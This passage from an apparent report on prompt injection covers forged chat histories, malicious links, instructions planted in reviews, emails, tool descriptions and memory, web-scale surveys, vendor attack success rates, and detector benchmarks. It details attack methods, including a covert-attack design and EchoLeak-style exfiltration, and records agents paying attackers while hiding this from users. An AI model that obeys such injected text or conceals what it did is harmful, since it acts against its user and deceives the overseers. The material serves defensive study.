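But the operator has other evidence, including the whole message, the account or session that sent it, and everything the sender tried before. Varda's attacker asks about booking rules, then function names, then the format of a payment record. Any one of these questions might be innocent, but few travellers would ask all three. For this reason, Amit recommends monitoring for hostile behaviour at every stage of an attack.

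Blocking the sender also limits the number of tries. If an attack works 2% of the time, an operator that recognises the failures and suspends the account after five tries instead of 50 cuts the attacker's chance of success from about 64% to about 10%. An attacker with ten accounts still gets 50 tries, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to open an account. Freysa's players sent an average of only 2.5 messages each, so counting failures per account would have missed many of the attempts to manipulate the agent.

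The account is also weak evidence if the attacker can use someone else's or make one up. De Ceukelaire's forged sender address made the request look like a customer's, and the VPNs in the Meta case made the attackers' location look normal. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* lists unverified chat IDs among the flaws in the rail company's chatbot that security testers published in December 2025. An operator can't reliably attribute a series of attempts to one person if its software accepts any ID the browser sends.

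Companies that provide models act against accounts on a much larger scale. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed. It banned 1.45 million in the second half of the year, according to the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The July edition (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, or about 11% of appeals. The higher share of reversals may mean that broader enforcement caught more innocent users, or that reviewers became more lenient. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they are weak evidence about prompt injection.

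Providers publish less about how they judge whole conversations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators learn of suspicious activity from automated tools, staff, outside partners or public sources, work out what the person was doing, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the safeguards. When Anthropic discovered an extortion operation in 2025, for example, it banned the accounts and built a classifier for that kind of activity (Anthropic, 2025). Bans have limits here too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who attacked other organisations for about three weeks using an API key stolen from one victim.

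All of this concerns people who misuse the model through their own account with the provider. Someone attacking a shop's chatbot usually has no such account. The chatbot's requests reach the provider under the API key of the shop or the plugin company, so blocking that key would shut down the chatbot for every customer. The shop or the plugin company is responsible for limiting an individual abusive visitor.

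### Messages that the user did not write

An attacker can get a message sent in a user's name, most simply by persuading the user to paste it into the chat. Microsoft (2026) lists this among the ways to plant false entries in an assistant's memory, the notes that some assistants keep between conversations. The log shows an ordinary message from a genuine user, so banning the sender would punish the victim. An interface could record that the user pasted the text, but people often paste harmless text too.

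A link can do the same with one click. Most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address and open with that text already in the input box, and some run it immediately. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence an assistant's memory. They were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button. The prompt contained the request for a summary that the user expected, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the senders were real businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft counted attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time.

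Attackers can also use links to steal data. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at the security company Varonis demonstrated on Microsoft's Copilot. One click sent the researchers the user's name, location and details from past chats, and the attack kept running after the user closed the chat window. Microsoft fixed the flaw. In June 2026, an update to Varonis' *Reprompt* announced a similar attack on Copilot's search tool for companies, which can access any work file the user can.

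With a prefilled link, the assistant's chat log again records the text as the user's. The evidence of who wrote it is in the link itself, which may survive in email records, browser history or a company's web traffic logs. Microsoft recommends searching these records for links to AI assistants with prompts containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This takes little effort and would have caught the promotional prompts, but an attacker who knows the search terms can use other words.

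An attacker can forge conversation history without involving a second person. A model keeps no memory of a conversation between requests, so software has to resend the earlier messages each time. If the operator's server stores them, a visitor can add only a new message. But many systems store the history in the visitor's browser, which sends all of it back with each request. A visitor with basic technical skills can edit that request to insert replies that the model never gave or orders that the operator never wrote. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) describes a version in which the attacker adds a false reply where the model offers to provide forbidden material, and then types "yes".

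Kaya and colleagues found that 8 of the 17 plugins they studied, used on about 8,000 websites, accepted histories from the browser without checking them. Seven of these allowed forged system messages as well as forged replies. The researchers compared the same attack instructions in different roles, using the simulated sales chatbot with the stricter system prompt. On the five OpenAI models, with ten attempts per model, the success rates were:

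| Attacker's goal | Typed as the user | Forged assistant message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| Write code | 0% | 22% | 62% |
| Post a malicious link to the whole company | 0% | 34% | 40% |

The plugins in effect let visitors give their messages a higher rank in the instruction hierarchy. On 300 live websites, a simple typed request for the system prompt worked 1% of the time, while forged messages worked 55–56% of the time. Wording may explain part of that gap, since the typed request was not deceptive.

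The website owner would have had trouble finding the attacker's forged messages. None of the eight plugins showed any sign of the forgery in its dashboard. The dashboards listed the chatbot's original greeting even when the attacker had replaced it, and they left out system messages. For three plugins, the owner could find the forged text in the model provider's logs. After the researchers reported the problem, the most widely used plugin was fixed, and another began to log a warning but still accepted the forged messages.

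A server that keeps its own copy of the conversation can ignore the browser's version, or compare the two and treat any difference as a sign of tampering. Microsoft also suggests signing the history with a secret key so that the server can reject an altered version. Neither method requires judging what the text means.

Varda's attacker can use the same forgery to fake the payment. A false tool result in the history, with a plausible transaction ID, makes it look as if the payment function has already run, and the model may go straight to booking. The server's log of function calls would contain no matching payment. Amit proposes that the booking function look up the transaction ID in the payment database before it issues a ticket, whatever the conversation contains.

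## Instructions returned by an API call

Varda's attacker had to forge a tool result to fake the payment. Attackers who can write to something an assistant reads don't need to, because the application itself fetches their text and adds it to the context as a genuine API response.

### Where the attacker's text enters the loop

When Carlos asks the mail assistant to summarise a message that an attacker wrote, the function that fetches mail returns the attacker's text to the model. The model reads it before choosing its next step. If the model obeys the text, it calls the function that creates a forwarding rule, and the application runs the call with Carlos's permissions.

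Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, describe this loop mathematically. The state after step t is S_t = (T_u, A_1:t, O_1:t), where T_u is the user's task, A_1:t are the model's actions so far and O_1:t are the responses it has received. Each action A consists of some reasoning and a set of function calls C. The next step is then

A_t+1 = π(S_t), O_t+1 = Exec(C_t+1)

where π is the model and Exec is the software that runs the calls. Every action depends on the whole state, so one hostile response can influence all the later actions in the run. The attack succeeds if any call serves the attacker's task. The user normally sees only the text of the last step.

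### A product review that deletes an account

PortSwigger's *Lab* is a practice exercise on a deliberately vulnerable online shop. The goal is to delete the account of Carlos, a customer who often asks the shop's chat assistant about a leather jacket.

The attacker asks the assistant what it can do and learns that it can change an account's email address and delete accounts. A request to delete an account fails because the attacker has not logged in. The attacker then registers, logs in and asks the assistant to change the account's email address, which it does without asking for more information. Deletion will probably work the same way for whichever account is logged in.

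The attacker now needs a way to get text into Carlos's chat. When the attacker asks about an umbrella, the assistant's answer includes information from customer reviews. The attacker then posts a review that names an administrator as its author and claims in it that the umbrella is out of stock. The assistant starts to repeat the claim, which confirms that a review can change its output.

The next review is friendly but ends with a fake end-of-review marker and what looks like a message from the user asking the assistant to delete the account. The attacker asks about the umbrella again, and the assistant deletes the attacker's own account. The attacker then registers a new account and posts the same review for the jacket. When Carlos asks about the jacket, the assistant fetches the review and deletes his account.

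The assistant could delete Carlos's account because it was working in his session, even though the attacker had no permission to do so. PortSwigger warns that the model's responses vary and that the wording may need adjusting. The company built the exercise to be solvable, so it can't show how often real shops are open to such an attack.

### Who can write to the source

Customers write the lab's reviews, but the reviews are stored in the shop's own database, and a developer could easily treat anything from that database as trustworthy. Customers may also write the support tickets, profile names and delivery notes that an assistant reads. The operator has some advantages here because it knows which account wrote each field, can delete the text, and can stop the function from returning fields that the assistant doesn't need.

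The operator has much less control over email and public web pages. Anyone can send Carlos an email. A web page can have several authors, so a reputable site may carry a hostile comment or job advertisement. The site's reputation is poor evidence that any particular sentence on it is trustworthy.

An attacker who runs the server can also choose what to return each time. The server could send harmless text to a person's browser and an injection to an agent, or return only harmless text until the operator has approved it. An investigator who visits the address later may see something different from what the agent read, so the operator needs to keep a copy of the original response. A server can also do harm without getting the model to obey a command. Google found a site with an injection that tried to send AI agents to a page that streams text forever, perhaps to waste their resources or make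 them time out.

### Tool descriptions and saved memories

A tool contributes other text besides its API responses. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attacker can inject instructions into the data or the tools that a model uses, possibly without any input from the user.

A tool's description covers what the function does and which arguments it takes. The application usually adds it to the context before the conversation begins, so a hostile description can influence the model even if the model never calls that tool. For example, the description of a weather tool could include an instruction to send a copy of every email to the tool's maker. The model has to follow some of what a description contains, such as how to format a date, so it can't ignore all instructions there. A company controls the descriptions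 of tools it writes itself, but it should review the descriptions of other tools it connects to and check them for later changes.

An injection can outlast the session it arrived in if the agent saves it to memory, because the application adds saved notes to the context of later sessions. An attacker's email could tell the mail assistant to save a note that Carlos likes copies of his invoices sent to a certain address. The assistant might do nothing else suspicious that day. Weeks later, Carlos asks it to deal with an invoice, the application loads the note, and the assistant sends a copy to that address.

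Deleting the email and starting a new conversation would remove an ordinary injection, but not this one. The note also looks more trustworthy than the email did, because the assistant wrote it and it describes Carlos's wishes. The promotional links that Microsoft found were also meant to plant such notes, but a user had to click them, while the agent only has to read an API response. An application can make these notes easier to investigate by recording which outside text was in the context when the assistant saved each one.

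### What researchers have found on the web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages each month. Its researchers first searched for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were false alarms, because research papers and security blogs quote the same phrases. To filter these out, Google's model Gemini judged whether each match was suspiciously out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

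Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone. Other site owners wanted to improve summaries of their pages, promote their businesses or keep AI agents away. A small number of injections were attempts to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the files on the user's machine. Google considered the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed and found few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published.

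The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't give the number of pages behind that percentage, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. The archive also leaves out most social media and any page behind a login.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They checked the matches by grouping and manual review. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) from only 285 hosts.

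Site operators had placed 81% of these injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in third-party material the sites published, such as job postings, and 2% were in comments and similar user contributions. A browsing agent is therefore much more likely to meet an injection from a site's owner than one from a stranger who tampered with the site, at least among injections that use known phrases.

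The researchers added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They sorted these by apparent purpose, and some had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 |
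| Override instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common, used 3,504 times, is an instruction to return random numbers. Many of these texts are closer to a "keep out" sign than to an attack on the user, though they would still be prompt injections if they made an agent act against the user's wishes. However, the disruptive group includes 157 attempts at more dangerous commands, such as deleting files or database tables.

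Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected text up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structural markings, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. An application that strips a page down to plain text may therefore remove cues that help the model recognise an injection.

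Both studies probably underestimate attackers' skill. They began with known phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid, and a targeted email would never appear in a public archive. Their results are good evidence that crude injections are already common enough for a busy agent to encounter, but weak evidence that more sophisticated ones are rare.

### From planted text to real harm

A web page containing injected instructions causes harm only if an agent reads and follows them. AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* describes a website that combined 24 injection techniques in December 2025 to try to get past AI systems that screen advertisements. The attempt was serious and commercially motivated, but the page's text can't show whether it caused any of those systems to approve an advertisement.

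EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is stronger evidence that such attacks can work against a widely used product. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft later fixed it. Copilot can read a company's emails and files. Willison explains that the attacker's text made Copilot look up private data and put it into the address of a link in its answer. Opening that link would send the data to the attacker's server. Copilot had classifiers to stop injections, but the researchers got past them.

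Willison had seen the same kind of theft in a dozen other products. It becomes possible when a system has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, which shows that a theft was possible, not that a criminal had carried one out. The two web studies don't identify victims either.

### How often attacks succeed against recent models

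Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. Attack success rates in these reports depend heavily on the surface (the environment the agent works in) and on how many attempts the attacker gets.

VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one success in 200 would have been almost certain, so some test scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others.

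Safeguards made a larger difference for a browser agent running on Opus 4.8, released in May. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, the safeguards cut the attack success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5% when the model reasoned before acting. With reasoning turned off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

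The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in July also had a success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, a test of this size could not rule out a weakness in about 2% of real situations.

Coding agents have improved too. Digital Applied (2026), a company that advises businesses on AI, reports results for adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they face. With 200 attempts per scenario, these attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8.

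The best comparison between developers comes from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
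| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the attack success rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. This broke the record on this benchmark that Anthropic had announced for Mythos 5 only a month earlier. These figures for competing models come from Anthropic's own system card, although an outside company designed the test. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 is hard to compare with them because it covers only known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and reports a robustness score instead of an attack success rate.

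Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model got worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste into the chat, which arrives in the user role.

Graphical interfaces also remain difficult. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attacks in coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed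 in November (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

An attacker who can reach many people can compromise some of them even with a low success rate. If an email works against 0.2% of assistants and the attacker sends it to 10,000 users, about 20 attacks will succeed. No single user would see the repeated failures that might reveal an attacker in a chat.

### What differs for detection

Carlos is unlikely to report an injection he can't see. About 70% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a web response that a browser doesn't display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (the technical fields a server sends before the page). Many of the others used tiny letters, colours that matched the background or elements that covered the text.

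This concealment can help a defender, because software can compare what a person would see with what the model will read. Khodayari and colleagues did this by loading each page in a browser, finding the injected text and checking its size, contrast and position. Ordinary pages also contain plenty of hidden text, such as metadata and collapsed menus, so hidden text alone doesn't prove an attack, but it is much more suspicious when it addresses an AI system.

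Someone who sends Carlos a hostile email won't see the assistant's reply and may not know whether he ever asked for a summary. Attackers can make up for this by practising first, as PortSwigger's attacker does with an umbrella and a test account. Anyone who can buy the same assistant can practise on it too. Attackers can also get feedback by writing an injection that makes the agent contact an outside server. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 prompts of this kind that site owners had written as traps to reveal visiting AI agents.

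If the mail assistant creates a forwarding rule after reading a hostile email, the call comes from Carlos's session, so the operator should trace the text to its source instead of suspending his account. For a product review, the operator should find the account that posted it and check that account's other reviews. For an email or a web page, the operator can search its logs for other users whose assistants received the same text.

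Injected instructions are in one respect easier to detect in API responses than in chat messages, because content such as a product review has no good reason to tell an assistant to delete an account. But some responses legitimately contain instructions, including README files and the security articles that caused Google's false alarms, so classifiers that screen API responses still miss some injections and flag some harmless text.

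### Could the user notice from the final reply?

Even if Carlos never sees the injected text, he might notice the attack if the assistant mentions the new forwarding rule in its answer. Lee and colleagues measured how often agents give users this chance. They call a successful attack overt if the final reply reveals the injected task or its effects, and covert if it doesn't. The usual attack success rate is then the sum of the two:

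attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

In one test, a user asked a banking agent for total spending in March. The agent read an injected instruction and sent a small payment to the attacker, with the name of the user's music service in the subject line. It then gave the user the correct total without mentioning the payment. In another run, a different model followed an injected instruction to change the user's password, and began its answer by saying it had done so.

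The researchers examined 2,087 successful attacks to find out why the replies differed. Agents tend to describe whatever they did last. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent ended its run right after the injected task, while in 68% of the covert cases, it went back to the user's task before answering.

They used this pattern to design a new attack. The injected text claims to be a follow-up from the user, asks the agent to do the attacker's task first and then tells it to resume the original request. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, with 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. The table compares it with an earlier attack that presents the injection as an important message from the user. None of these runs used a defence, and all the percentages are shares of the 949 runs:

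| Model | Earlier attack: succeeded | Earlier attack: covert | New attack: succeeded | New attack: covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 47.8% | 38.5% |

Attacks with similar success rates can differ greatly in how visible they are. An attack that puts fake role tags inside the API response succeeded 32.1% of the time on LLaMA, almost as often as the new attack, but was covert in only 2.6% of runs. When the researchers added the instruction to return to the user's task, it was covert in 26.3% of runs.

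Defences were more reliable at reducing the number of successful attacks than at making the remaining ones visible. One defence checks whether each function call serves the user's task. On Qwen, it cut the new attack's success rate from 55.4% to 11.2%, but nearly all of the remaining successes were covert. With a warning to ignore instructions in tool output, the attack succeeded about as often as before, but the covert rate fell from 36.0% to 21.0%, so users would have had more chances to notice the attack.

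GPT-4o labelled which replies were covert. In a sample of 500 successful attacks, it labelled 198 as covert and human reviewers labelled 201, so its overall count seems reliable. The four target models are older and weaker than the ones in the recent system cards, so the high attack success rates against them shouldn't be applied to current models.

A covert attack may leave other signs. The new attack often interfered with the user's own task. On Qwen, it reduced the share of tasks completed correctly from 89.7% to 35.1%. A user might therefore notice a wrong or incomplete answer, though probably without guessing the cause. Lee and colleagues tested only single requests to agents that hide their intermediate steps. A user who can watch the function calls as they happen, or who asks follow-up questions, might catch some of the attacks that are not apparent from the final reply.

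## Classifiers that screen messages and API responses

Carlos may not see the injected text or any trace of it in the assistant's reply, so operators often have software check each piece of text before the model acts on it. The software can be a small text classifier, a second language model acting as a judge, or a probe that reads the assistant's activations. Each produces a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the text counts as an attack.

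### How each detector produces a score

A text classifier is a small language model that reads a whole passage and outputs two numbers, z_attack and z_harmless, instead of predicting the next token. A standard formula turns them into a probability:

p(attack) = exp(z_attack) / (exp(z_attack) + exp(z_harmless))

Developers train these classifiers on passages labelled as attacks or harmless. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a classifier that anyone can download. In its example, a greeting scores 0.001, and a command to ignore earlier instructions and explain something unsafe scores 1.000.

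Classifiers are fast. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the larger of the two versions processes 512 tokens in 92 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, and the smaller takes 19. Neither version can process more than 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at once, so developers have to split a longer email into segments and screen each one. Many other classifiers, when run as their documentation describes, cut off text beyond their limit and leave the end of a long document unscreened.

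A judge is a general-purpose model that answers a question about the text, such as whether an API response tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. An application that only reads the answer has no threshold to adjust. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, instead used the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

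A judge can compare an API response with the user's request, whereas most classifiers cannot take the request as input. A judge also takes more compute to run. Liu's two judges had 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, and each had to process every response separately.

An activation probe uses numbers that a model computes anyway. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, took the 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message and trained a simple classifier on them:

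score = σ(w · h + b)

The symbols h, w and b mean the same as in the role probes, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. This probe learned to separate attacks from harmless prompts instead of one role from another. An operator who cannot read the activations of a closed model can run a small open model beside it and probe that one.

### Where the detector sits

A classifier or judge can check each typed message before it reaches the model, and the application blocks any message that is flagged. For API responses, the check runs before the application adds the function's result to the context. If a response is flagged, the application can drop it or stop the task and ask a person. A probe works slightly later because it needs activations, which exist only once a model has read the text. If the application probes the assistant's own model, the text is already in the context, but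 the application can still stop the next function call.

User messages and third-party data call for different screening standards. Meta's 2024 model card *Prompt Guard 86M*, for the first version of the classifier, describes two labels for attacks. "Jailbreak" covered explicit attempts to override the system prompt. "Injection" covered commands that seem out of place, such as an instruction on a web page to recommend one product over all others. Meta advised developers to apply only the jailbreak label to users' messages, since users need freedom in how they talk to an application. It advised using both labels for third-party data, because nobody expects to find prompts there and an injection can harm the user.

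Meta found the injection label "too broad to be useful" and dropped it from Prompt Guard 2. The classifier now flags text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whichever channel the text came through. An email that politely asks Carlos's assistant to forward an invoice falls outside what the classifier is meant to catch, because it doesn't explicitly override anything.

### Typed jailbreaks and planted instructions

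Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, compared detectors on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some datasets contain attacks that a user would type, such as role-play jailbreaks, and others contain instructions planted in emails, tables, code or tool responses. Five contain only harmless text.

Researchers usually train a detector on part of each dataset and test it on the rest. The probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when tested this way. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one left out. The AUROC fell to 0.912. The drop was larger on two smaller Qwen models, at 15 to 17 percentage points.

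One likely reason is that each dataset has a recognisable format. A second classifier, trained on the same activations, identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe can score well on them by recognising the source without detecting the attack. Fomin tried seven standard methods of reducing this reliance, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

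The next table compares the probe, always tested on a dataset it was not trained on, with three existing detectors. The two rows in each pair have the same false-positive rate on harmless prompts. Fomin did not retrain the existing detectors, so their training data may include some of the test data.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
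| Prompt Guard 2 | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Probe at the same rate | 20.4% | 20.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (a filter for harmful content) | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Probe at the same rate | 55.6% | 60.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, without examples | 60.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Probe at the same rate | 62.7% | 64.9% | 4.4% |

The judge detected jailbreaks well but missed nearly all the indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2's performance dropped less between jailbreaks and indirect injections, and it flagged less than a tenth as many harmless prompts as the judge did.

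The attacks differ as well as the channels, so the channel alone does not explain these differences. Jailbreaks tend to ask for forbidden material. Most of the indirect injections come from BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts instructions into emails, tables and code, and some of those instructions are harmless, such as a request to recommend a book. Fomin's judge had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and a request for a book recommendation would not normally count as unsafe, even when it is misplaced. The result is still relevant to deployment, since instructions planted in emails often ask for something ordinary.

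The wording of the judge's prompt also strongly affected both detection and false positives. On a sample of about 10,000 indirect injections and harmless texts, the original prompt caught 11.0% of the injections with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Adding three examples raised detection to 46.0% and false positives to 3.5%. Telling the judge that it was a security analyst raised detection to 93.0%, but it then flagged 18.9% of harmless texts overall and 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. A judge's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its exact prompt and false-positive rate.

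In Fomin's table, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections at a 0.4% false-positive rate and the probe caught 20.5%, although Fomin writes in the introduction that the probe does better at matched rates. The probe is better than Llama Guard and the judge at their higher false-positive rates, and it can handle conversations with tool descriptions, which Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard cannot represent. Zenity has a commercial interest in showing that agents need more than the existing filters, though Fomin published the code.

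False alarms also depended on the kind of text. At its default threshold, the probe flagged 0.4% of one collection of typed instructions and 17.4% of the business emails from Enron, an American energy company. An operator who set the threshold on chat messages could get many more false alarms than expected when screening email. Detection also depended on the underlying model. The probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of injections in tool responses, when it ran on Llama-3.1-8B, and none when it ran on the 2-billion-weight Qwen model.

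### Fifteen detectors on the output of tools

Apart from emails and typed prompts, much of what an agent reads is account records, search results and short confirmations that an action has gone through. Liu measured how 15 downloadable classifiers and two judges perform on such text.

Liu started from AgentDojo, which comes with the correct sequence of function calls for each of its simulated tasks. Running those calls without a language model produced 339 responses from 97 tasks, all of them harmless because nobody had planted anything. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated environment and ran the same calls again. Any response that differed from the clean version counted as injected. (Searching for the attack text would have missed some, because AgentDojo rearranges line breaks when it formats a response.)

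The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It supplied 1,533 harmless responses. Liu created 584 injected responses by adding InjecAgent's attacks to product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write on a marketplace. BIPIA was a third test.

The table gives false-positive rates at each detector's default threshold, and detection rates at a threshold where the detector flags 1% of the harmless texts in the same test. Choosing the threshold on the test data slightly overstates the detectors' performance, since a real operator has to choose it in advance.

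| Detector | Harmless flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless flagged, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
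| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranked first of 15 classifiers on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo, where it missed 98% of injections. The rank correlation between detection on BIPIA and on AgentDojo was 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.28, which could easily be chance with 15 classifiers.

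The ranking by false alarms was more stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. False alarms on ordinary prose did not predict this ranking. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's responses. The responses that classifiers wrongly flagged contained no instructions. For example, PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change that the user had requested.

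The judges ranked in the middle. Given the user's request, Qwen2.5-7B caught 57.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench, while Llama-3.1-8B caught 55.3% and 78.3%. Llama's training data ended six months before AgentDojo's release, so the model cannot have memorised the attacks. Both judges caught less than 15% of injections on BIPIA.

The detection rate of the larger Prompt Guard 2 depends heavily on the test. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Meta measured 97.5% on a private set of jailbreaks, while Liu found 69.4%, 57.9% and 10.4% on the three benchmarks of planted instructions.

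### Why the form of the training text matters

Liu looked for an explanation in the training data, which only two of the detectors' developers had published in enough detail to check.

PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, consisting of emails, tables and code answers with and without attacks. Liu's test used different attacks, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. The 95.1% therefore measures how well PIGuard handles new examples similar to its training data.

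Training on the exact words of an attack did not help PIGuard catch it when the surrounding text was new. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short typed prompts. In the τ-bench responses, all 62 appeared inside product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the responses containing attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those containing attacks that were not.

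Horizon-Labs, by contrast, had the best results on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found no attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent, and none of AgentDojo's attack templates, in the five sources in its training data that contain agent or tool-output injections. Its developers had trained it on other instructions planted in documents and tool responses, so its training data included attacks of the same form.

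Training a classifier to detect injections favors any feature that separates them from harmless text, and which features do so depends on the surrounding text. In typed prompts, the word "ignore" may be enough. *InjecGuard* (2024) showed that ProtectAI v2 gives that word so much weight that it flags harmless sentences containing it. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) reported that a ProtectAI detector trained on typed injections detected planted ones only when they contained the familiar command to ignore earlier instructions.

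Some of the evidence from training data is limited, because only nine InjecAgent attacks were new to PIGuard and Liu's search would have missed paraphrased copies. But the results across all three benchmarks agree, and they suggest that a detector's performance on chat messages is a poor predictor of its performance on API responses.

Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. Some instructions in BIPIA ask for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and every other approach caught at most 20%. These results show that most detectors do not flag an instruction just for being out of place.

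### From error rates to alarms and blocked tasks

Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 API responses a day and 10 of them contain injections. With Prompt Guard 2's detection rate on AgentDojo and a false-positive rate of 1%, the company can expect:

injections caught = 10 × 0.694 ≈ 7

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

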